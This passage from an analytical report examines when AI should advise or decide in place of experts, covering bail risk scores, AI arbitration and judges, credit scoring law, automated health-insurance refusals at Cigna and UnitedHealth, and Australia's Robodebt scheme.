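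Building the ratio into a model's training can work less well than adjusting the model's predictions afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained software to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays for a user who considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By that user's standard, a model trained without the weighting and adjusted afterwards did better than one trained with it. They argue that heavy weighting pushes all predictions upwards, which leaves the model less to gain from learning to tell intermediate cases apart.

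It is also unsafe to let any language model take the last step, from probability to decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models the costs of both kinds of error and asked for a probability and a decision. Without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted its own stated probability. When the researchers withheld a cost, the models rarely pointed out that it was missing. Reasoning and extra training helped a lot, and larger models are more consistent. But a buyer can avoid the problem by asking the model for the probability and applying the threshold in ordinary code.

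When people disagree about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss, one option is to calculate the ratio at which the best choice changes and ask whether anyone seriously holds a view on the other side of it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using 1,891 bail cases from a randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. A false alarm here means requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it. Judges alone did better than the score alone if a false alarm was at least 1.78 times as bad as a miss. Below that, the data didn't show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. These results are interim, but they narrow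 a dispute about values to questions such as whether an unnecessary cash bail is at least about a third as bad as a release that ends in a violent crime.

### What expected cost leaves out

An error that somebody will correct does less harm than one that stands. In diabetic eye screening, for example, the prospect of correction lowers the cost of a false alarm more than the cost of a miss. The cost of each error should account for the chance that someone will correct it, which depends on whether anyone is checking.

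A review has to come before the decision takes effect, as Penda found in Kenya. If experts can't respond in time, the institution has to either let the software act or choose a safe default for waiting cases.

All the totals above need miss and false alarm rates, but some errors never come to light. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. This is called the selective labels problem. The Wisconsin trial partly solved it by randomly choosing which cases came with the score. Both groups should therefore contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble, so if judges release fewer of these people in one group, that group has more unnecessary cash bail by the same amount. This comparison measures the difference the score makes to judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the score acting alone.

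A hundred doctors make different mistakes, but a fault in one program affects every similar case until somebody notices. A 1% chance of a fault that causes 10,000 errors has the same expected number of errors as a steady rate of 100, but most institutions could cope only with the steady rate. Errors can also cause further errors when AI agents act on each other's work. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), harm per unreviewed action rises with the share of actions that go unreviewed. Without that effect, the best policy is to review every action or none. With it, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions in an example where an unreviewed action does a third as much harm as a review costs.

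At the first set of costs, AI alone has an expected cost of about 0.2 per case. A catastrophic failure with a one-in-a-million chance per case and a cost of 200,000 would double that. But ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure, far more than any trial in this report included. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One option is to choose the arrangement whose worst plausible result is least bad. In the bail study, a cautious rule of this kind would let the score replace a judge's decision only where the score did better even under the least favourable assumption that fitted the data.

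People weigh the harms of each error differently, so a crowded emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent may each have a good reason to prefer a different threshold. The two errors also often harm different people. Unnecessary cash bail harms the defendant, while a wrong release may harm a stranger. Using a single ratio to weigh the two errors settles that conflict without making the choice visible, which is a reason to publish the ratio.

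### A checklist for any field

1. How common is the condition, and how often do the expert and the AI each miss it or raise a false alarm? Use recent local cases, with the threshold that will be in force.
2. How often do both make the same mistake? If they usually fail together, a partner adds little.
3. How many false alarms is one miss worth? Write down a range if people disagree, and check whether the best arrangement changes within it.
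4. What would it cost to flag everyone, or no one? An arrangement that can't beat both isn't worth buying.
5. Does the plan depend on people responding well to advice or alerts? If so, run a pilot and measure how often they accept correct and incorrect ones before counting any benefit.
6. What does an expert's reading cost, and can the expert finish before the decision takes effect? When experts are scarce, send them the cases with the largest expected saving.
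7. Which error can somebody still correct, and who will do it? Let the AI act alone first where its mistakes are easiest to undo, which may mean only when it clears cases or only when it flags them.
8. Will anyone find out the truth about the cases the AI settles? If not, have experts examine a random sample, or assign some cases at random to a different arrangement.
9. How many cases could one fault affect before anyone noticed? Set a limit on that number and name the person who can stop the system.
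10. Is any single outcome too terrible to set against savings elsewhere? If so, keep the AI from causing it at all, since an average can't show that it is safe.
11. Who bears each kind of error, and did they have any say in the ratio?

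## Which role do courts and arbitrators accept?

Courts and arbitrators mostly accept AI as an assistant, but they differ on how much of the work it may do. Some US judges see a risk score before they set bail. Some arbitrators, private judges whom parties to a dispute can agree to use instead of a court, can now receive a complete draft of their decision.

| Use | What the AI produces | Role | Current position |
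|---|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Summaries, legal sources, passages of text | Assistant | Tolerated if a person does the reasoning |
| Bail decisions | A risk score and a recommendation | Assistant | Dozens of US jurisdictions use one |
| Proposed decisions | A full draft decision | Assistant, or nearly an autonomous judge if nobody reads the case file | One major arbitration service offers it, for a narrow class of disputes |
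| Binding decisions | The judgment itself | Autonomous judge | EU lawmakers want a person to decide |

### Research and drafting

In April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitrator's decision, or award, in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and the province's health agency. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. The court held that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power", according to *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

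According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the court's decision depended on whether the parties had received the procedure they had chosen. The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that an award may stand if AI played only a minimal or secondary part, but not if invented sources form the core of the award's reasoning.

That leaves open the harder case of an arbitrator who asks an AI system who should win, confirms that every source it cites is real, and adopts its analysis. The award contains no invented law, but this arbitrator has arguably delegated more than one who let AI polish the prose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first US court case to raise the question of whether AI-assisted drafting means that an arbitrator has outsourced the job.

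Invented citations are easy to catch. A clerk with a legal database, or an AI auditor connected to one, could have stopped the Quebec award before anyone signed it, but might not notice that an arbitrator had adopted someone else's reasoning.

### Risk scores before trial

After an arrest, a US judge often has to choose between releasing the person without payment and requiring cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the score in the Wisconsin trial discussed in the last section, rates the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

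*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the Wisconsin trial as the first randomised field test of how risk scores affect judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that judges made wrong decisions about as often with the score as without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model gave worse results. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the same trial, found hints that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

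Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Chance determined whether the judge saw the score for a given defendant. Utah judges make this decision from paper files, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer speaks to them. The two trials give these figures:

| | Wisconsin, without score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, without score | Utah, with score |
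|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 37% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The PSA recommended cash bail for about a third of defendants in both states, which was stricter than the Wisconsin judges and far more lenient than the Utah judges. Seeing the score brought judges about six percentage points closer to it in each state, so its effect on defendants depended on how strict their judges already were. Even with the score, the Utah judges required cash bail more than twice as often as it recommended.

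It is harder to say whether the Utah judges improved. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. If two people each have a 30% risk of rearrest, bail might prevent an offence by one and make no difference to the other, or even make things worse. A judge who considers only the risk would treat them alike.

Imai and colleagues compared judges with and without the score under many assumptions about how much harm cash bail itself does, how bad a new offence is if the judge had required bail, and how much to regret requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often judges with the score did better. Under many other assumptions, the data couldn't show which group did better. The method also assumes that the researchers know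 everything that influenced the judges. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because the researchers obtained the files the judges had read.

Researchers can also test an assistant by examining the cases where the expert overrules it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for bail decisions in one US city. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

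This seems to conflict with the Wisconsin study, where the score alone tended to do worse than the judges. In particular, it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. But the two studies covered different judges and measured performance differently, and a court can't assume its judges resemble either group. If Angelova and colleagues are right, a court would gain most by letting only its best judges override the algorithm. To do that, it would first have to rank its judges by accuracy, which would be hard to reconcile with their independence.

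Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change how much a judge stands to lose from a decision, presumably because a judge who followed official advice can more easily defend releasing someone who then commits a crime.

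Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

### Would an AI judge follow the law?

Errors in real judgments are hard to count because lawyers disagree about the right answer. An experiment can avoid this by using a case designed to have a known answer. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges.

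In the case, a woman is badly hurt in a car that her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and similar losses at $750,000. The judge has to decide whether the law of Kansas or Nebraska applies. Kansas law, as the materials described it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. Klerman and Spamann varied three things:

- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which the judge picks whichever state has the strongest overall connection to the dispute and the people in it. The researchers took that to be the state where both people lived.
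- The accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

The case had eight versions, each with one answer that the researchers considered correct. Any other answer counted as an error. The judges had 50 minutes to read the legal arguments and decide. GPT-5 read the same documents and answered each version 25 times, for 200 answers in total.

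GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its answers and the judges in 52% of theirs. Neither favoured the sympathetic party. The judges tended to avoid the cap, applying it 31% of the time though the law called for it 46% of the time. They departed further from the law under South Dakota's loose standard than under Wyoming's firm rule.

Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors. South Dakota's standard lets a judge weigh several connections, and one judge sensibly chose Kansas because the car came from there and the accident and medical treatment happened there. If such answers are acceptable, the gap between GPT-5 and the judges is smaller than 48 points. Wyoming's rule leaves no such choice, yet some judges there still got the answer wrong, possibly because they confused the two states or thought the cap unjust.

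The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the judges, who in real cases have clerks, colleagues and more time. And 200 answers from one model are more like one judge answering 200 times than like 200 judges. Posner and Saran agree with this criticism, and tested seven other models:

| Model | Answers that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
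| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 followed South Dakota's standard every time and never followed Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. A Wyoming court that relied on it would get every case of this type wrong.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had earlier tested GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether his conviction required proof that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, though his attitude was legally irrelevant.

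The 31 federal judges in the original experiment gave the precedent little weight and were more likely to rule for the remorseful defendant. Law students and GPT-4o mostly followed the precedent. Attempts to prompt the model into deciding like the judges failed.

Legal scholars call the students' approach formalism and the judges' approach realism. Realists hold that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an injustice or a bad policy, and that these departures help the law develop and keep public support. On that view, a model that always follows the rules could be a worse judge than one that sometimes departs from them.

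The car accident case gives this argument some support. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap for violating the right to a jury trial. The judges who avoided the cap in the experiment had shared an intuition that soon became law. But the Kansas court explained its reasons publicly, while most participants in the experiment never mentioned the cap's effect on the injured woman. If judges bend a rule without saying so, nobody can tell whether they acted on principle or were careless.

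### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration has moved further than the courts, because the parties can choose their own procedure. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched a service that it calls the AI Arbitrator. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, and describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. It handles only construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, without live witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out the process:

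1. Both parties agree to use the service. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties can comment on it, and a human arbitrator sees their comments.
4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues, which the arbitrator edits, and then an analysis of each issue, on which the arbitrator can give it feedback.
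5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary, then signs and issues it.

Under this report's definitions, the AI is an assistant because an expert sees its draft and decides. On Liu and Liu's scale, it is at A2, where a person must authorise each action. In *The AI Arbitrator*, the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke similarly calls the system a supervised workflow for a specific subset of cases and "not a robot judge".

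How close the AI comes to being an autonomous judge depends on whether the arbitrator reads the parties' documents or only the AI's account of them, which the process doesn't specify. An arbitrator who reads the documents can disagree with the draft on the merits, while one who reads only the AI's summaries can check whether the argument is consistent but not whether it overlooked a clause in the contract. The arbitrator may also anchor on the AI's proposed result, since it arrives with a summary and an analysis before the arbitrator has written anything.

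The parties' checks can catch misread documents, as when a builder notices that the AI has misread an invoice. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't object to its reasoning until the award is final. By then it is usually too late, because courts set aside awards only on narrow grounds, and a mistake about the law is often not enough. The most useful figure the AAA could publish is how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount awarded after reading the draft.

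Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. No report of a first award seems to have appeared since. The AAA says early results show cases finishing 20% to 25% faster and costing at least 35% less, but these figures probably come from tests or estimates, since Quinn Emanuel quotes almost the same ones while reporting no awards. Bloomberg Government reported a different estimate, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a cut of 40% to 50%.

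Low demand is understandable, because the side that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process once a dispute starts, and few construction contracts signed before the launch could have named the AI arbitrator. The AAA has since added a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide its case. The simulator may spread faster than the AI arbitrator because it needs only one side's consent, but its forecast may be too optimistic, since it relies on that side's account.

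Opinion among arbitration professionals may be shifting. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which those who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, as the title claims, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it.

### Why keep a human judge?

One argument against AI judges is that people accept judgments they dislike partly because they accept the process that produced the judge. Posner and Saran doubt that voters or politicians would tolerate being judged by a machine they cannot influence through appointments. One reply is that both sides in an arbitration can consent to the software as they would to a human arbitrator. Consent can't justify much in a criminal court, where the defendant has not chosen to be there.

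Parties are also entitled to reasons. The Quebec court stressed that written reasons help people understand and trust a decision. Language models can now write good ones. Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every case. It is harder to tell whether the stated reasons explain the result, since a model can justify opposite conclusions from the same evidence, as GPT-4o did with the radiology report. Human judges aren't fully open either, as their silence about the cap suggests. But lawyers can question a human judge's reasoning during a hearing, and a judge who gives false reasons can face consequences.

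Courts audit their decisions through appeals. An appeal works best when the appeal judges are likely to notice what the trial judge missed. If courts at both levels relied on the same model, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the appeal would correct few of them. Appealing an AI decision to human judges avoids this, provided the losing party can afford to appeal and the judges look at the evidence afresh.

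The argument about lawmaking applies mainly to higher courts. Judges there settle new questions and sometimes abandon old rules, and a system that learns from past judgments has no obvious authority to do either. But most cases make no new law. A dispute over an unpaid invoice usually needs someone to establish the facts and apply a settled rule, the type of task GPT-5 did best.

Supporters of AI judges also point out that hearings are slow and that many people with a good claim never bring it because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. For these people, the alternative to an AI decision may be no decision, just as the alternative to AI eye screening was often no examination.

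The bail and car accident studies both suggest that inconsistency is another large problem. Software doesn't automatically remove it. Posner and Saran cite a study in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to the same legal question in up to half of the cases tested. Newer models seem much more consistent, but they can still give the same wrong answer every time.

The experiments gave judges and models the same written file, with the facts already settled, so none of them tested how well AI judges a witness. Quinn Emanuel notes that critics of the AI Arbitrator worry most about tasks such as weighing evidence and judging credibility, and the AAA has avoided these for now by limiting the service to documents.

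### What the rules allow

The European Union's AI Act allows AI in the courtroom, but it classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. That brings extra duties, including human oversight. The same rule covers similar systems in arbitration, so a European version of the AI Arbitrator would probably count as high-risk. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published judgments, are not classed as high-risk.

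The Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has already finished. An auditor that checks a finished judgment for invented citations might qualify. The exemption never covers systems that profile individuals, so a bail score would not qualify.

The Act's preamble says that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides how courts interpret a law but doesn't create a prohibition by itself. Still, a European government that wanted software to issue judgments would have to explain how it could do so despite this sentence.

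People usually suggest trying AI judges on small claims first. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Estonia was planning an AI judge for contract disputes worth less than €7,000, and many articles about AI and law have repeated this. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing one. Even so, commercial interest in the courts is growing. In September 2026 the legal technology company Clio hired the AAA's chief executive, a former chief justice of Michigan, to run its judiciary business, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

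A small claims pilot could meet several objections to an AI judge. Both parties could opt in, the sums would be small, and either side could ask for a new hearing before a human judge. The court could also send a random share of the cases to human judges who hadn't seen the AI's answer, to learn how often the two disagree. A panel of senior judges could then review the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the software.

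## Which role is accepted in credit, insurance and welfare decisions?

Lenders, insurers and welfare agencies let software decide far more cases on its own than courts do. Many lenders accept software as an autonomous judge that can both approve and refuse loans. In US health insurance, some lawmakers and officials insist that software may approve a request but only a person may refuse it. An Australian welfare agency, by contrast, let software demand money from people unless they could prove the software wrong.

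### Why these fields automated first

A large insurer or bank makes millions of decisions a year, most of them about sums that matter little to it. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, that refusing a health claim through the usual process, in which a nurse screens it and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a $150 test is cheaper than that, but software that can refuse claims at almost no cost makes refusing cheaper than paying.

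Lenders, insurers and welfare agencies rely mainly on appeals to correct mistakes, but few people appeal. US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them, according to PBS News Hour. An insurer loses money whenever it wrongly pays a claim, but the patient bears the cost of a wrong refusal unless the patient contests it.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $350 each, and 5% of the patients appeal and win. The insurer pays $17,500 and keeps $332,500 that it owed. If it counted only its own losses, a wrong refusal would cost it a twentieth as much as a wrong payment. By the threshold rule, it should then refuse any claim with more than about a 5% chance of being invalid. If it bore the patients' losses too, the threshold would be 50%. Real insurers also pay to handle appeals and risk lawsuits and damage to their reputation, so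 they have reasons to set a threshold higher than 5%.

A lender has more reason to avoid wrong refusals, because each one costs it the interest on a good loan. But it rarely finds out about them, because lending has the same selective labels problem as bail.

### How a lender's software decides

When someone applies for a loan online, software typically checks their identity and a few fixed rules, such as a minimum age. It then fetches their record from a credit bureau, a company that collects data on people's debts and payments. A scoring model uses the record to estimate the chance of default, and the software applies the lender's thresholds to approve the application, refuse it or refer it to an underwriter. This is a deferral rule, like the one for disease screening, except that the software may also set the interest rate.

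Some systems can recommend approval but not refusal. Desktop Underwriter, which the US mortgage company Fannie Mae provides to lenders, either recommends approving a loan or refers it back to the lender, who may assess it by hand. A referral can still end in refusal, because some lenders won't have an underwriter assess a difficult application.

US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. With a simple points system, the reasons are easy to find. Suppose a lender gives up to 100 points for payment history, 80 for low debt and 50 for a long credit record, and requires 150 in total. An applicant who gets 60, 30 and 40 points falls 20 short. They lost 50 points on debt, 40 on payment history and 10 on the length of their record, so the refusal letter should list debt first and missed payments next.

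That letter might lead the applicant to notice a loan on their record that they have already repaid. More complex models have no such list of points, so lenders have to estimate how much each factor contributed. Different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions, including refusals, that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article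 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies without anyone having to invoke it.

The CJEU had to decide who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells scores to banks. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman called OQ in the court papers asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its general method but kept the factors and their weights secret, arguing that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so she went to court.

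In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By this report's definitions, SCHUFA's score was formally advice from an assistant, but the court in effect treated it as an autonomous judge because banks seldom departed from it.

The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. The law firm TLT explains that if Article 22 had not covered SCHUFA, the company would not have had to provide the information that people are entitled to about automated decisions. The bank could not have provided it either if it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

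The ruling's reach depends on how closely lenders follow the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this finding. A score that banks often overrule might not count as a decision, and the CJEU gave no figure for how often banks must follow a score for it to count. According to Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allows this kind of scoring.

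In 2025 the CJEU ruled, in a case involving the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. The ruling helps applicants who ask for an explanation, but the rest still depend on the lender to get the decision right.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. If the procedure on a claim doesn't match the diagnosis, the software sends the claim to a Cigna doctor for refusal. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that the doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

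The savings depended on reviewing claims quickly. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost $200 per claim, reviewing those claims would have cost $3.6 million, so a rule that made doctors read each file would have led Cigna to keep paying for the test.

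Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor rejected the appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would normally require a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

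Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment. It also says that most patients pay nothing extra even when a claim is refused. Cigna says that the process isn't AI, and in a court filing Cigna (2025) denied that it is an "algorithm". A fixed list is much simpler than a language model, but even simple software is an autonomous judge in this report's sense if no expert reads the file.

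A lawsuit that patients filed against Cigna in California in 2023 illustrates how hard it is to contest an automated refusal. The Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx refusal. There were no such letters for these three, and they had no other evidence that PxDx had been used.

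The same judge, Dale Drozd, let other claims continue. Cigna promises in its insurance plans that a medical director will decide what is medically necessary, and it argued that PxDx meets this requirement because its doctors control the process. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes Drozd's reply that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Judges assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd hasn't ruled on what Cigna did.

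By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two remaining plaintiffs planned to ask the court that October to let them represent other patients. The trial was set for November 2027. Another group of patients is suing in Connecticut over PxDx.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth describes its nH Predict tool as an assistant. The tool estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital, including how long they should stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used the tool to refuse care that the patients' insurance covered.

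UnitedHealth says nH Predict is only a guide for families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Experts held to such a target aren't free to disregard the tool's advice. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day projection would leave less than five hours of leeway, and even if it applied only on average, staff would have to offset longer stays with shorter ones.

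The complaint also alleges that patients won more than 90% of their appeals against these refusals. The error rate for all refusals may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but the figure suggests that many people who accepted a refusal could have won.

No court has yet decided whether the software determined the refusals. In March 2026 a judge granted, at least in part, the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

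### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI. The welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits every two weeks based on what people earned in that period, while the tax office held annual figures. When the two sources didn't match, Centrelink's software divided the annual income evenly across the year and used the result to estimate what the person should have received.

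Averaging income over the year can give the wrong answer for people whose income varies, including many who need benefits for only part of a year. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on the benefit, so they owe nothing. But their average income over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, which would have reduced the benefit to $50. Over the 13 fortnights on the benefit, the software calculates a debt of $5,850.

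Before Robodebt, staff usually investigated mismatches, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and enter their earnings online. If they didn't, the software used the average. The agency went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

An institution can cancel the debt of a person who wins an appeal and keep applying the same faulty rule to everyone else, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't cite them.

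In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared that one woman's averaged debt was invalid. In 2021 the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed around A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before it began, officials had received legal advice that income averaging didn't fit the law. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but it lost money. Holmes's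 57 recommendations included publishing the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and giving people a clear way to seek a review.

Human approval alone would not have fixed Robodebt, because staff would have approved the same unlawful debts based on averaged income. To fix it, officials would have had to establish what each person had earned in each fortnight, which nobody could have done for 20,000 cases a week.

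### Machines may approve, only people may refuse

California's SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, applies the approve-only principle to health insurance software. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law doesn't cover Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, or plans that employers fund themselves.

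The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on an older, similar provision of California law, which requires a competent licensed physician to make refusals on grounds of medical necessity. If their allegations are true, that rule didn't, in practice, stop Cigna from using software to refuse claims.

Medicare began a larger test of the principle on January 1, 2026. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, WISeR, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services it considers prone to waste or fraud, such as spinal steroid injections, and hired technology companies to review them. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, describes the procedure. A doctor may ask for approval before treatment,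 and Medicare will then generally pay if the company agrees. A doctor who treats first must send the company supporting documents before Medicare will pay.

The companies may use AI, but a licensed clinician has to review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Doctors have more time and expertise to dispute a refusal than a patient with a $350 bill.

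Results from Texas suggest that human review can matter. About 62% of requests there are approved on first submission, and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The later stage therefore approves nearly 60% of the requests that don't pass at first. Some of these may succeed because the patient's doctor sent missing documents rather than because the reviewing physician disagreed with the software. Either way, automatic refusal at the first stage would have turned down many patients who qualified.

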